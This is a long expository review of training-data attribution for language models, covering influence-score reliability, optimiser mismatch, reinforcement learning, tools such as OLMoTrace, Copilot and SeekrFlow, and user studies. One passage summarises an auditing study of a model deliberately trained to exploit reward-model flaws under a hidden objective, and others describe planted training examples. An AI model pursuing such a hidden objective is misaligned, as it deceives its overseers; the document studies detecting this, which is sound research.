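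Panda and colleagues found that changing the order of two training images can change an influence score. They trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping only the first two images of one digit. The first image had a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower one when it came later. Their method, f-INE, is meant to avoid this problem. It records gradient similarities throughout a run, for batches with and without the suspect data, and compares the two distributions. Across three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS, relative to their average size.

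Comparing whole distributions can also catch examples that averages miss. One planted instruction asked for a story about Joe Biden's childhood and was paired with a subtly cynical answer. LESS gave it a score near zero because its average similarity to the test questions was unremarkable. f-INE ranked it in the top tenth of the data because the similarity was unusually high at some checkpoints. Panda and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it is little evidence of how often f-INE catches examples that LESS misses.

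Instability can come from the choice of test prompts as well as the training run. When Habibi and colleagues repeated their analysis with different samples of 2,000 prompts, the five features with the largest weights in their account of the behaviour overlapped only partly between samples (Jaccard similarity of 0.25 to 0.67). The overall direction of the weights was much more stable, and larger samples improved stability. Consistency evidently also depends heavily on the target. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports highly consistent rankings across random seeds when the target was an internal mechanism that continues repeated patterns in text.

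### When the formula describes a different training run

Many attribution formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If one parameter typically has a gradient of 10 and another a gradient of 0.1, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far, while AdamW moves both by about the same amount. For a model trained with AdamW, a formula that assumes SGD would therefore give the first parameter far too much weight.

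Deng, Hu and colleagues measured the resulting error in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026). Trajectory-based methods follow an example's effect from the step where the model saw it to the end of training. To find the real effect, they left one example out of one step and repeated the rest of the run. They then compared two formulas' rankings of the examples with the ranking by real effect, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. All the models were trained with AdamW.

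| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Simple network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
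| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but a relative gain can make a method look better than it is. For the convolutional network at the higher learning rate, the improvement was 500%, but the ranking was still nearly useless.

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that each parameter update responds linearly to a small change. Deng and colleagues found that this error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left. Rankings within a batch were almost perfect near the end of the run and much worse near the beginning, so the method is least reliable for data the model saw early. A developer investigating a failure can't reduce the error by lowering the learning rate, because the model has already been trained.

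The researchers offer a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. In tests on digit classifiers, the estimated and real errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. A developer could use the formula to set aside the scores with the largest estimated errors. For choosing data during training, the researchers recommend predicting an example's effect only a few steps ahead. In one experiment, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001.

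Data order and changes in the learning rate are easier to handle, because a program can replay both from the training log. That is a good reason to keep the log, along with checkpoints and the optimiser's averages. The researchers did not test models larger than 1 billion parameters or training with reinforcement learning.

Training in several stages creates another mismatch, because a formula applied only to the fine-tuning data will always rank some fine-tuning example first, even if the model learned the behaviour in pretraining.

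### False leads in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a response's effect on training can depend on the model's other responses. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal studied a method in which the model writes four responses to each prompt. The method weights each response by the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

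Nautiyal first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ten supervised examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the responses could earn a bonus reward by containing "QZXBT". Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could find the responses that had earned the bonus, which were about 9% of the total.

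The methods' precision of 38–42% was no better than the 39–42% achieved by ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour. The bonus had made the rewards within groups unequal, which produces larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something, but had not identified what taught it the nonsense word.

Part of the problem was that the record held only one gradient per step, so all the responses in a step got the same score. Nautiyal therefore generated new responses from saved checkpoints and computed a gradient for each response. The next table shows how well the direction and the size of the gradient distinguished responses with the nonsense word, after correcting for fluency. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

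| Training run | Direction of gradient | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The three runs differed only in their random seed, yet each supports a different conclusion. Just generating new responses from the second model lowered its score from 0.62 to 0.53. The correction for fluency was necessary because the models had come to use the nonsense word in most of their responses. A response without the word was therefore unusual, and measuring the probability the model assigned to each response worked at least as well as any gradient method.

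In all three runs, the gradient for the nonsense word itself matched a target built from real occurrences of the word in responses. Its match with a target that put the word at the start of an invented reply was near zero or negative. This suggests scoring the relevant words instead of whole responses, though the evidence comes from a single planted word.

Anyone who attributes behaviour in reinforcement learning should compare the method with gradient size and fluency, and repeat the test with several runs and several sets of responses. They should also check what the software records. An early version of Nautiyal's program saved only the first 65,536 parameters, which included none of those for the nonsense word.

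### Examples that hide each other

Suppose a training set contains the mislabelled triangle problem twice, as copies A and B. The numbers below are invented.

| Training data | Probability of "48" | Loss on "48" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 0.97 | 0.03 | 48 |
| Without A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 |
| Without B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 |
| Without either | 0.10 | 2.30 | 24 |

Removing either copy alone leaves the answer unchanged and barely changes the loss, but removing both corrects the answer. The two leave-one-out effects add up to about 0.04, less than 2% of the joint effect of 2.27. A more accurate approximation wouldn't help, because the leave-one-out effects are correct. A developer who looked only for examples with a noticeable effect would find neither copy, so recall would be zero.

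Retraining on random subsets of the data, as the datamodels method does, can reveal such pairs. If every run omits a random half of the data, copy B is missing from half of the runs, and the average effect of copy A rises to about 1.1. But with ten copies, the other nine are all missing in only one run out of 512, and the effect nearly disappears again. Searching for near-copies of every suspect example, then scoring or removing the whole group, takes less compute than retraining. Attributing the failure again after each repair also helps, because examples that ranked low before may now rank high.

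Examples can also depend on each other. Chang and colleagues describe a question about a man's native language for which the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. The model can only get from that passage to "Dutch" by also using the fact that people in Amsterdam speak Dutch. If removing either fact makes the answer wrong, each gets full credit, and adding the two scores counts the effect twice.

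Their results may also show redundancy at a larger scale. TrackStar returned fewer passages stating a fact when that fact appeared at least 10,000 times in the corpus. When the fact was the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, TrackStar's top passage was about an orchestra from Amsterdam. The researchers suggest that the model learns common facts early, so the gradients for those facts have almost vanished by the end of training. Ambiguous questions in the benchmark may explain part of the drop.

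Redundancy makes rankings less consistent, too. *From Behavior to Provenance* notes that small changes in the estimates can reorder interchangeable examples, which may be why the scores were more stable when added up by source. Two lists with few examples in common may therefore point to the same source.

### What researchers have measured on large models

| Property | What damages it | Evidence from models with 7 billion parameters or more |
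|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Related data, noise, a mismatched formula | Removal tests after fine-tuning; single training steps for pretraining data |
| Attribution recall | Redundancy, a mismatched formula | Planted fine-tuning examples |
| Consistency | Noise, redundancy | A few fine-tuning runs |
| Relevance | Partly related data | Whether passages state a fact |
| Efficiency | The extra runs needed to check the other four | Running times and memory for many methods |

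The largest gaps are in measuring recall and consistency for pretraining data. Testing consistency would require pretraining the same model again. Chang and colleagues report a kind of recall for their 8-billion-parameter model, the share of facts for which a supporting passage appeared in the top ten. It was 51.5% for TrackStar, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the causes the method found.

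Results from small models may not be reliable estimates of these missing figures. Nguyen and colleagues found that attributions became noisier as models became more complex. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew, influential passages were more likely to state the relevant fact. Attributions for large models could therefore be easier to interpret but harder to reproduce than those for small models.

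## Showing attributions to people who use model outputs

A developer who doubts an attribution can check it by changing the data and retraining. Someone who receives a contract clause or a block of code from a model can only decide what to do from the sources shown. Which sources would help depends on what the person wants to know.

| Question | Link that answers it | Where to search |
|---|---|---|
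| Is this right? | Corroborative | Trustworthy, current documents |
| Where did it come from? | Contributive | The model's training data |
| Is it copied? | Depends on the meaning of "copied" | Training data or published work |
| Does its source fit my case? | Both | Training data, and documents about the user's own situation |

Asking whether a model's output is copied can mean two things. To show that a model memorised a passage, Worledge and colleagues require a training document that both matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it. A programmer worried about licences may only need to know whether the same code exists elsewhere, regardless of what the model learned it from.

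### What the studies of users asked

Worledge and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that people who work with AI want both kinds of link, but this evidence is less direct than the citation suggests.

For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and other technical staff. They showed participants code that real models had written and asked what a fictional engineer called Alex would want to know. The questions fell into eleven categories. The most common category was what input the model can take, with about 16% of the questions. Performance, which includes whether the code is correct, came fourth, and training data came eighth.

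Participants who asked about training data mostly asked about the whole collection, such as where the code in it came from. Worledge and colleagues treat participants' interest in how the model generates code as a need for contributive attribution. But a typical question was "How exactly does it generate code?", which a general description of the model would answer better than a list of influential examples. Most engineers had not used code-generation tools in 2022, so regular users might now ask different questions.

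The other study, *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users needed to understand. The answers are second-hand because they came from designers rather than users, and they mostly concern analytics and decision-support products rather than models that write text. The researchers also brought a list of likely questions that already included some about training data and performance. Neither study tested whether users would want a ranked list of training examples for a particular output.

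### A rental contract

The need for both links is clearer in a legal example from Worledge and colleagues. A lawyer asks a model to draft a rental contract and wants to be sure that it does not borrow from contracts written for other states or countries. The contract must also comply with local law.

Suppose the property is in state A, and the draft gives the landlord 30 days to return the deposit. Contributive attribution indicates that the clause probably came from leases in state B. That makes the clause suspect, but both states might allow 30 days. A search of state A's current statutes then shows a limit of 14 days, so the clause is wrong.

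The training data can't settle that point, even if it includes state A's statutes, because the law may have changed since the developer collected them. Worledge and colleagues suggest searching a separate repository updated more often than the model.

| Likely training source | Current law in state A | What the lawyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leases from state B | Contradicts the clause | Rewrite it and check the other clauses for borrowed terms |
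| Leases from state B | Supports the clause | Keep it, but check the other clauses |
| Leases from state A | Contradicts the clause | Rewrite it and check whether the law has changed |
| Leases from state A | Supports the clause | Keep it |

Current law alone determines whether the clause can stay. The training source helps the lawyer guess what else might be wrong with the draft, such as a notice period or a legal term that only state B uses.

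In this example, showing the most similar sources could also mislead the user. The 14-day statute covers the same subject as the clause, so a search would rank it highly, and a lawyer who saw the citation without opening it might assume it supported the draft. Worledge and colleagues propose a check that flags contradictions as well as support. If the search finds nothing, either the clause is wrong or the repository is incomplete.

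In medicine, the kind of attribution needed also depends on the task. Clinicians who ask a model a question need citations to evidence, and Worledge and colleagues mention two companies, MediSearch and OpenEvidence, that broadly limit their sources to research from reputable venues. One supporting study may not be enough for a claim about how well a drug works, so recall matters here too. When a model summarises a patient's notes, the evidence has to come from those notes. Contributive attribution is more useful to the developer in this case, because strong influence from medically irrelevant training data would be a reason to monitor the model more closely.

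### OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace is a tool from Ai2 that finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its training data. Ai2 offers it in the Playground, its public website for trying its models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear verbatim in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
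2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest products. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 for a response of 450 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches into one highlight, and merge results from the same document.
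5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response as the query.

The first step is fast because an index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. If the whole phrase is missing, the entry that matches the most of its beginning is next to where the phrase would have been. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

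The user sees highlights in the response and a panel of matching documents, with brighter colours for documents that BM25 scores as more relevant. For most pretraining documents, the user can also find the address of the original web page. When a model stated that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025), Ai2's announcement, advises users to check that such documents come from trusted sources before gaining confidence in the claim.

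Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as citations that support it. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) is less careful and tells users that with OLMoTrace they can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Hanna Hajishirzi, a research director at Ai2, took a middle position, telling GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

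The warning is right, because we can't determine the leave-one-out effect from a match. The model might produce a stock phrase even if it had been trained without any of the matching documents.

*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) gives an example in which the model, asked for a biography of Willison, wrongly stated that Willison had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a document about somebody else. None of the documents shown were related to Willison. The matches could explain some of the wording but not the false claims.

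Liu and colleagues used a language model to rate whether the documents in 98 conversations were on the right topic. It rated 63% of the first-listed documents as relevant, and 55% of the top five. The scale measured only whether the topic matched, so a false document on the right topic could get the highest score.

A single highlight can mislead as well. Because the tool merges overlapping stretches, a highlighted sentence may not appear whole in any document.

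Missing highlights are even easier to misread. A true statement in new words has no verbatim match, and OLMoTrace shows only the most distinctive matches. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* nevertheless tells readers that text without matches may be a hallucination. The library's own example contradicts this. OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Ai2 was able to trace this false claim because it matched text in a set of post-training examples.

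Ai2 removed material with such dates from the post-training data of the 32B model. Retraining the 13B model without those examples would have tested whether they were the cause.

### Code references in programming assistants

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, also looks for matching text, but it searches an index of all public repositories on GitHub instead of its training data. It compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with this index. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere.

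In most code editors, a programmer who accepts a matching suggestion gets a log entry with the address of each matching file and its licence, if GitHub found one. In chat, a line below the response reports similar code and links to the details. When it introduced the feature, GitHub (2023) explained that programmers might want to learn from the other code, use an existing package instead of writing their own version, or give credit.

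Programmers or their employers can choose to block matching suggestions, but this setting doesn't work for Copilot's coding agent, which carries out tasks in the background. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log. A team that relies on blocking therefore has to read those logs to find matches.

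A match shows that similar public code existed when GitHub built the index, and the programmer can then check that code's licence. It doesn't show which copy came first or whether the model learned from any of them. For example, one sample log from GitHub lists two files that match the same short program, one under GPL-3.0 and the other with no licence found, but the entry doesn't identify either file as the original.

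GitHub expects matches for fewer than 1% of suggestions, but code without a match isn't necessarily original. In the editor, Copilot checks only suggestions that the programmer accepts unchanged, and it refreshes its index only every few months. Renaming variables can also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method, because each new name broke up the matching text.

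### Influence levels in SeekrFlow

SeekrFlow, a commercial platform for fine-tuning models, offers contributive attribution. A customer submits a question, usually with the model's answer, and gets back the question-and-answer pairs from the fine-tuning data that most influenced the answer. Each pair comes with an influence level (high, medium or low) and an identifier for its source file, so the customer can find and edit the original document.

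Seekr defines the levels in words rather than with a formula. "High" means that a pair strongly shaped the response. A user can reasonably read such pairs first, but the label doesn't show whether the answer would change without a given pair or whether the answer is true.

According to Seekr's guide, last updated in November 2026, the service covers only models trained after September 22, 2025, and excludes any that used preference or reinforcement fine-tuning. If a customer fine-tunes a model in several rounds, the results include only data from the latest round. An empty result may therefore mean that the relevant example was in an earlier round, or that the cause lies in the original model's pretraining, which the service doesn't search.

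Anyone using SeekrFlow to investigate a past answer should submit that exact answer. If the request contains only the question, SeekrFlow generates and traces a new answer, which may differ from the one the user saw.

| Tool | What it computes | What the user may conclude | What the user may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Exact matches with the training data | The model's training data contains these words | The documents caused the output or prove it true |
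| Copilot code references | Matches with public code on GitHub | Similar code exists, perhaps under this licence | The model copied this file, or unmatched code is original |
| SeekrFlow | Influence levels for fine-tuning pairs | These pairs are good candidates for the cause | The answer is true, or would change without them |

### Designing the display

A designer who wants to show sources has five choices to make. The rental contract shows what each one involves.

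A single clause or factual statement is usually easier to attribute than a whole contract, which is too large because one source will rarely support all of it. The chosen text has to make sense alone, so "It must be returned within 30 days" should become "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days" before the search for a source. If a sentence makes two claims, each may need its own source.

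The lawyer needs to search two collections, one of training documents and one of current law. The display should show the results from each separately, because in a single list, a lease that influenced the draft could look like legal authority for it.

Legal sources should be ordered by jurisdiction, then by whether the law is in force, then by similarity to the clause. For training documents, ordering by similarity or influence is more useful. Small changes to the ordering can matter. When Liu and colleagues changed OLMoTrace to favour distinctive stretches of text instead of the longest ones, the share of first-listed documents that were relevant rose from 57% to 64%.

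The label on an attribution should describe only what the method has established. Good examples are GitHub's "Similar code found" and the OLMoTrace panel's description of its results as documents with "exact text matches".

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A text match in the training data | "These training documents contain the same words" |
| An influence score | "We estimate that these examples influenced the answer" |
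| A retraining test | "A model retrained without these examples answered differently" |
| A source that a person has read and confirmed | "This source supports the statement" |
| No result | "No match in this collection on this date" |

The system should save its search results, because a lawyer who has to justify the contract a year later may not be able to repeat the search. OLMoTrace picks ten documents at random when a phrase is common, and GitHub's index changes every few months. Copilot's logs are a useful example, since they record the time, the place in the file, the licences and the addresses of the matching files. The addresses in GitHub's samples point to a fixed version of each file, so later edits don't affect them. For the contract, the record should also include the prompt, the full output, the model's version, the date of each collection, a copy of the legal text and a note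 of what the lawyer decided.

### Access to the training data

The main obstacle to tools like OLMoTrace is that most companies keep their models' training data private. Searching the data is a smaller problem. Liu and colleagues ran OLMoTrace on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 terabytes of disk and no GPU, and any company that holds a model's full training data could do the same.

A company may keep its training data private because choosing and cleaning data takes skill, and publishing the result would help competitors. Publishing could also expose the company to legal claims about how it collected the data, or break promises to the people and businesses that supplied it. Search tools increase these risks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can make copyrighted, personal or toxic material in the training data easier to find.

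Existing tools handle this problem differently. Ai2 publishes its data. GitHub searches public code, which reveals nothing about the training data but also can't show what the model learned from. Seekr shows customers their own fine-tuning data. A company with private data could run the search itself and return only the names of sources, or only documents it has permission to show. Users would then have to trust that the company had not left out anything embarrassing.

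Open data also lets outsiders do analyses that they can't do with a public search tool. Goodfire could trace OLMo 2's harmful answers to particular preference pairs because Ai2 had released them. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) used TrackStar to find which parts of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining data support reasoning about social situations. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so the study combined them into 576 groups by topic and format. Making the model unlearn high-scoring topics, such as literature, lowered its score on a test of social reasoning more than unlearning random documents from the same topics did. These results can help a researcher learn what a kind of data contributes, but they would not tell a reader where a particular sentence came from.

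## What studies with people have found

An accurate list of influential examples may not help the person reading it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to show the list to only some participants, then compare how many faults each group finds or how many decisions it gets right. Asking people whether they like the list, as the needs survey did, doesn't measure this. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that explanations can make people more confident, and make an AI seem more useful to them, without improving their decisions. Few experiments have involved attribution. Most of those are small, and most used classifiers rather than models that write text.

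### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a model might learn to diagnose arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would reveal such a fault to someone who didn't know what to look for.

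In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, judged dog breed classifiers. Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted signal. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each one for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

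| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, participants who saw influential images rated both the faulty model and the sound one a point lower than those who saw only predictions. The images seem to have made people warier of both models without helping them tell the two apart, and a warning didn't change that. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they saw the concept scores along with a warning. These ratings are medians on a five-point scale, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

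Tests without participants suggest why the images helped so little. The rankings for the faulty and sound models differed when Adebayo and colleagues traced test images containing the planted signal, but their statistical test detected no difference when they traced ordinary images. A developer therefore has to start from an image with the signal in it, which is hard to do without already suspecting the signal. The researchers computed influence on a simpler linear model that approximated the network, so a closer approximation might have worked better.

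*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may expose unknown spurious correlations. It measures whether explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound ones. People need such a difference to find the fault from the explanations, but they might still not notice it.

### Starting from a known failure

Debugging usually starts from a reported failure, which should make it easier than vetting an unfamiliar model. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes such a test on film reviews. The researchers planted words that indicated whether a training review was positive, such as certain neutral adjectives, common first names or male pronouns. Nine graduate students then examined reviews that the resulting classifier had got wrong and tried to name the planted words. Each student used three kinds of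 explanation, with ten reviews for each, and could also type in text to see how the model responded.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Important words highlighted in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

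Most students gave up early when they had only the plain list of influential reviews. The reviews could be long, and nothing showed which words mattered, just as the correctly labelled photos of sheep didn't reveal the red square. With those words marked, the training reviews seem to have helped more than highlights in the misclassified review alone, but a 15-point gap among nine people is weak evidence. The study also had no condition without explanations, so we don't know whether the plain list was better than no explanation.

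The researchers read influential examples themselves, with mixed results. For a hate speech classifier, they noticed nothing unusual. For a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, they saw that the influential questions often had the same form as the question they were tracing, "Is X the same as Y?" They then changed such questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed.

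### Asking a person to check the examples

*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) used a person's ratings to guide the repair of a model. The model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and it nearly always predicted yes when the second sentence reused words from the first. The researchers picked five test cases that showed this bias and found 20 influential training examples for each. A user rated from 1 to 5 how closely each example shared the misleading pattern. The system then made ten reworded copies of each example for every point in its rating and trained the model further on them.

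With the user's ratings, accuracy rose from 1% to 21% on sentence pairs with reused words where the right answer was no. When the system gave every example the top rating instead of asking the user, accuracy reached only 4%, although this version produced at least as many copies. On pairs where the right answer was yes, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 93% with the user's ratings.

The ratings came from a single expert, and 21% is still far worse than guessing. The gain also depended on knowing the fault in advance, since the ratings made almost no difference with randomly chosen test cases. Every version of the system used influence scores, so the experiment shows the value of the person's judgement but not whether influence scores are better than a simpler way of choosing examples.

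*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) compared influence with similarity, but without human participants. Its program, CINCER, checks the label of each new training example against the model's prediction. If the two clearly disagree, CINCER finds the older example that most supports the prediction and asks a person to check both labels, since either could be wrong.

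With a fifth of the labels wrong, CINCER found about 75% of the errors, while the other methods found 50%. Choosing the older example by influence also led to a better classifier than choosing the most similar one, on one dataset even when both approaches corrected the same number of labels. Teso and colleagues report no human participants, so these results show what a reliable checker could achieve. A human checker might be puzzled by an influential example that looks nothing like the new one. To reduce that risk, CINCER considers only older examples whose label matches the model's prediction.

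### Searching the data for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, then challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

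This result is encouraging for anyone who wants auditors to see the training data, but the successful teams also had the weights, and with only four teams, chance and skill could have mattered a great deal. Searching a dataset for suspicious documents also differs from reading a ranked list of influential ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether influence scores would have helped the teams.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

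Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide whether to rely on an AI's answer only as far as it lets them verify that answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it draws the path, you can check the path in seconds. This check can confirm the answer but can't refute it, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

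Fok and Weld tested the idea against published experiments, checking whether a person with an AI did better than either one alone, which is called a joint gain. Of the 29 results in their table, five involved explanations that allowed verification, and all five showed a joint gain. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and 21 showed no joint gain. The remaining three did show one, but people did just as well on that measure when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results.

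If Fok and Weld are right, a passage from a trusted source helps a user because the user can compare it with the answer, while a training example that caused the answer helps only if it is also good evidence. They accept that a faithful account of how a model works may be useful for debugging, which fits the division between contributive and corroborative attribution.

They also recommend measuring how well people do the task, not just whether they accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. For example, suppose two people use an AI that is right 10% of the time, and both can always tell when it is. When it is wrong, they do the task themselves, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but their overall accuracy is 82% and 55%.

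### Similar examples and reliance

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment on explaining AI predictions with examples. The 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They did 16 cases alone, then repeated them with an AI's prediction and one of two explanations. The explanation showed either how much each feature had counted toward the prediction or the two most similar training examples, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

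| Condition | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on professions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with AI and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People who were shown similar examples did better than either the person or the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, feature weights made people less accurate than they had been alone, but examples did not. Chen and colleagues call these figures exploratory, and the gain over working alone was statistically significant only on the professions task.

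Participants' comments suggest that when the AI had been wrong about both similar examples, they took this as a sign that it was unreliable on the current case and often overruled it. The benefit may therefore have come from seeing the AI's record on similar cases, which a list of influential training examples usually doesn't include.

The examples also had a drawback on professions. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they ended up right 58% of the time with examples and 72% with feature weights. An earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite found that examples did less than feature weights to encourage appropriate reliance. Their own experiment had no condition that showed the AI's prediction without an explanation, so it can't show how much the examples helped beyond the prediction alone.

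Most importantly, the examples were nearest neighbours. The researchers mention influence functions as a more sophisticated way to pick examples, but they chose the simpler method. The result is evidence for showing people similar cases with known answers, which doesn't require attribution.

### Sources in answers from language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people less likely to rely on a language model's wrong answers and more likely to rely on its correct ones. Fok and Weld's argument implies this result, provided that people can check the sources. The paper adds that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

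These sources are corroborative, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether contributive attribution helps people decide when to rely on a language model's output. The case for showing influential training examples to users of tools like those in the previous section therefore rests on argument and on what people say they want.

### Mistaking an example for a reason

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) explain how a correct attribution could mislead. In their thought experiment, a classifier predicts from photos whether animals are carnivores. It correctly labels a cat a carnivore, and an influence method returns a training photo of a tiger. A user might conclude that the model recognises members of the cat family, or that it treats striped fur as a sign of a carnivore.

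Now the classifier wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore, and the method returns the same tiger. This time the user may read the photo as a contrast and see stripes as the obvious reason the tiger counts as a carnivore and the lion doesn't.

The attribution is incomplete, so users can read the same photo in two ways. It could mean that the prediction would have been different without the tiger in the training data, or the tiger could just be a related case for comparison. Under either reading, the user has to guess which property the model used. Someone who guessed stripes would expect the model to call a zebra a carnivore, and could be badly wrong.

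A display could at least show whether the example pushed the model towards its answer or away from it. People would then know how the tiger affected the lion's label, but not whether stripes contributed to that effect. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting people test their guesses on further cases. The students who looked for planted words could do this, and they did so least when they saw only influential reviews.

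### An experiment that would separate cause from resemblance

None of these studies shows whether seeing the true causes of an output helps people more than seeing examples that resemble it. To find out, researchers need failures with known causes, much as Sindlinger and colleagues needed abilities with known sources.

Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a language model to answer questions about medicines, each with a different fault. The first copy would learn from examples that double the correct dose whenever the patient is a child. The second would learn from examples that double it whenever the question gives a weight in pounds. Both copies should then double the dose when asked about a child who weighs 40 pounds. The researchers would check that they do, that each copy otherwise fails only on the kind of question its own examples got wrong, and that a copy trained on neither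 set answers correctly.

Participants would see that wrong answer from one of the copies, along with one of four displays.

| Display | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No examples | How well people do unaided |
| Examples that taught this copy the fault | The benefit of a true attribution |
| Examples that taught the other copy its fault | The benefit of resemblance alone |
| The highest-ranked results of an influence method | How much of the benefit survives the method's errors |

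All the examples would carry the same neutral label, such as "related examples". Each set is the true cause for one copy and a lookalike for the other, so differences in length, wording or apparent quality would cancel out.

Participants acting as developers would predict which new questions the model gets wrong. For the first copy, they should predict errors on questions about children whose weight is in kilograms, but not on questions about adults whose weight is in pounds. They would then choose data to correct, and the researchers would retrain the model and count the remaining errors. Some participants should get a sound model, because the influential images in Adebayo and colleagues' study lowered people's opinion of both sound and faulty models.

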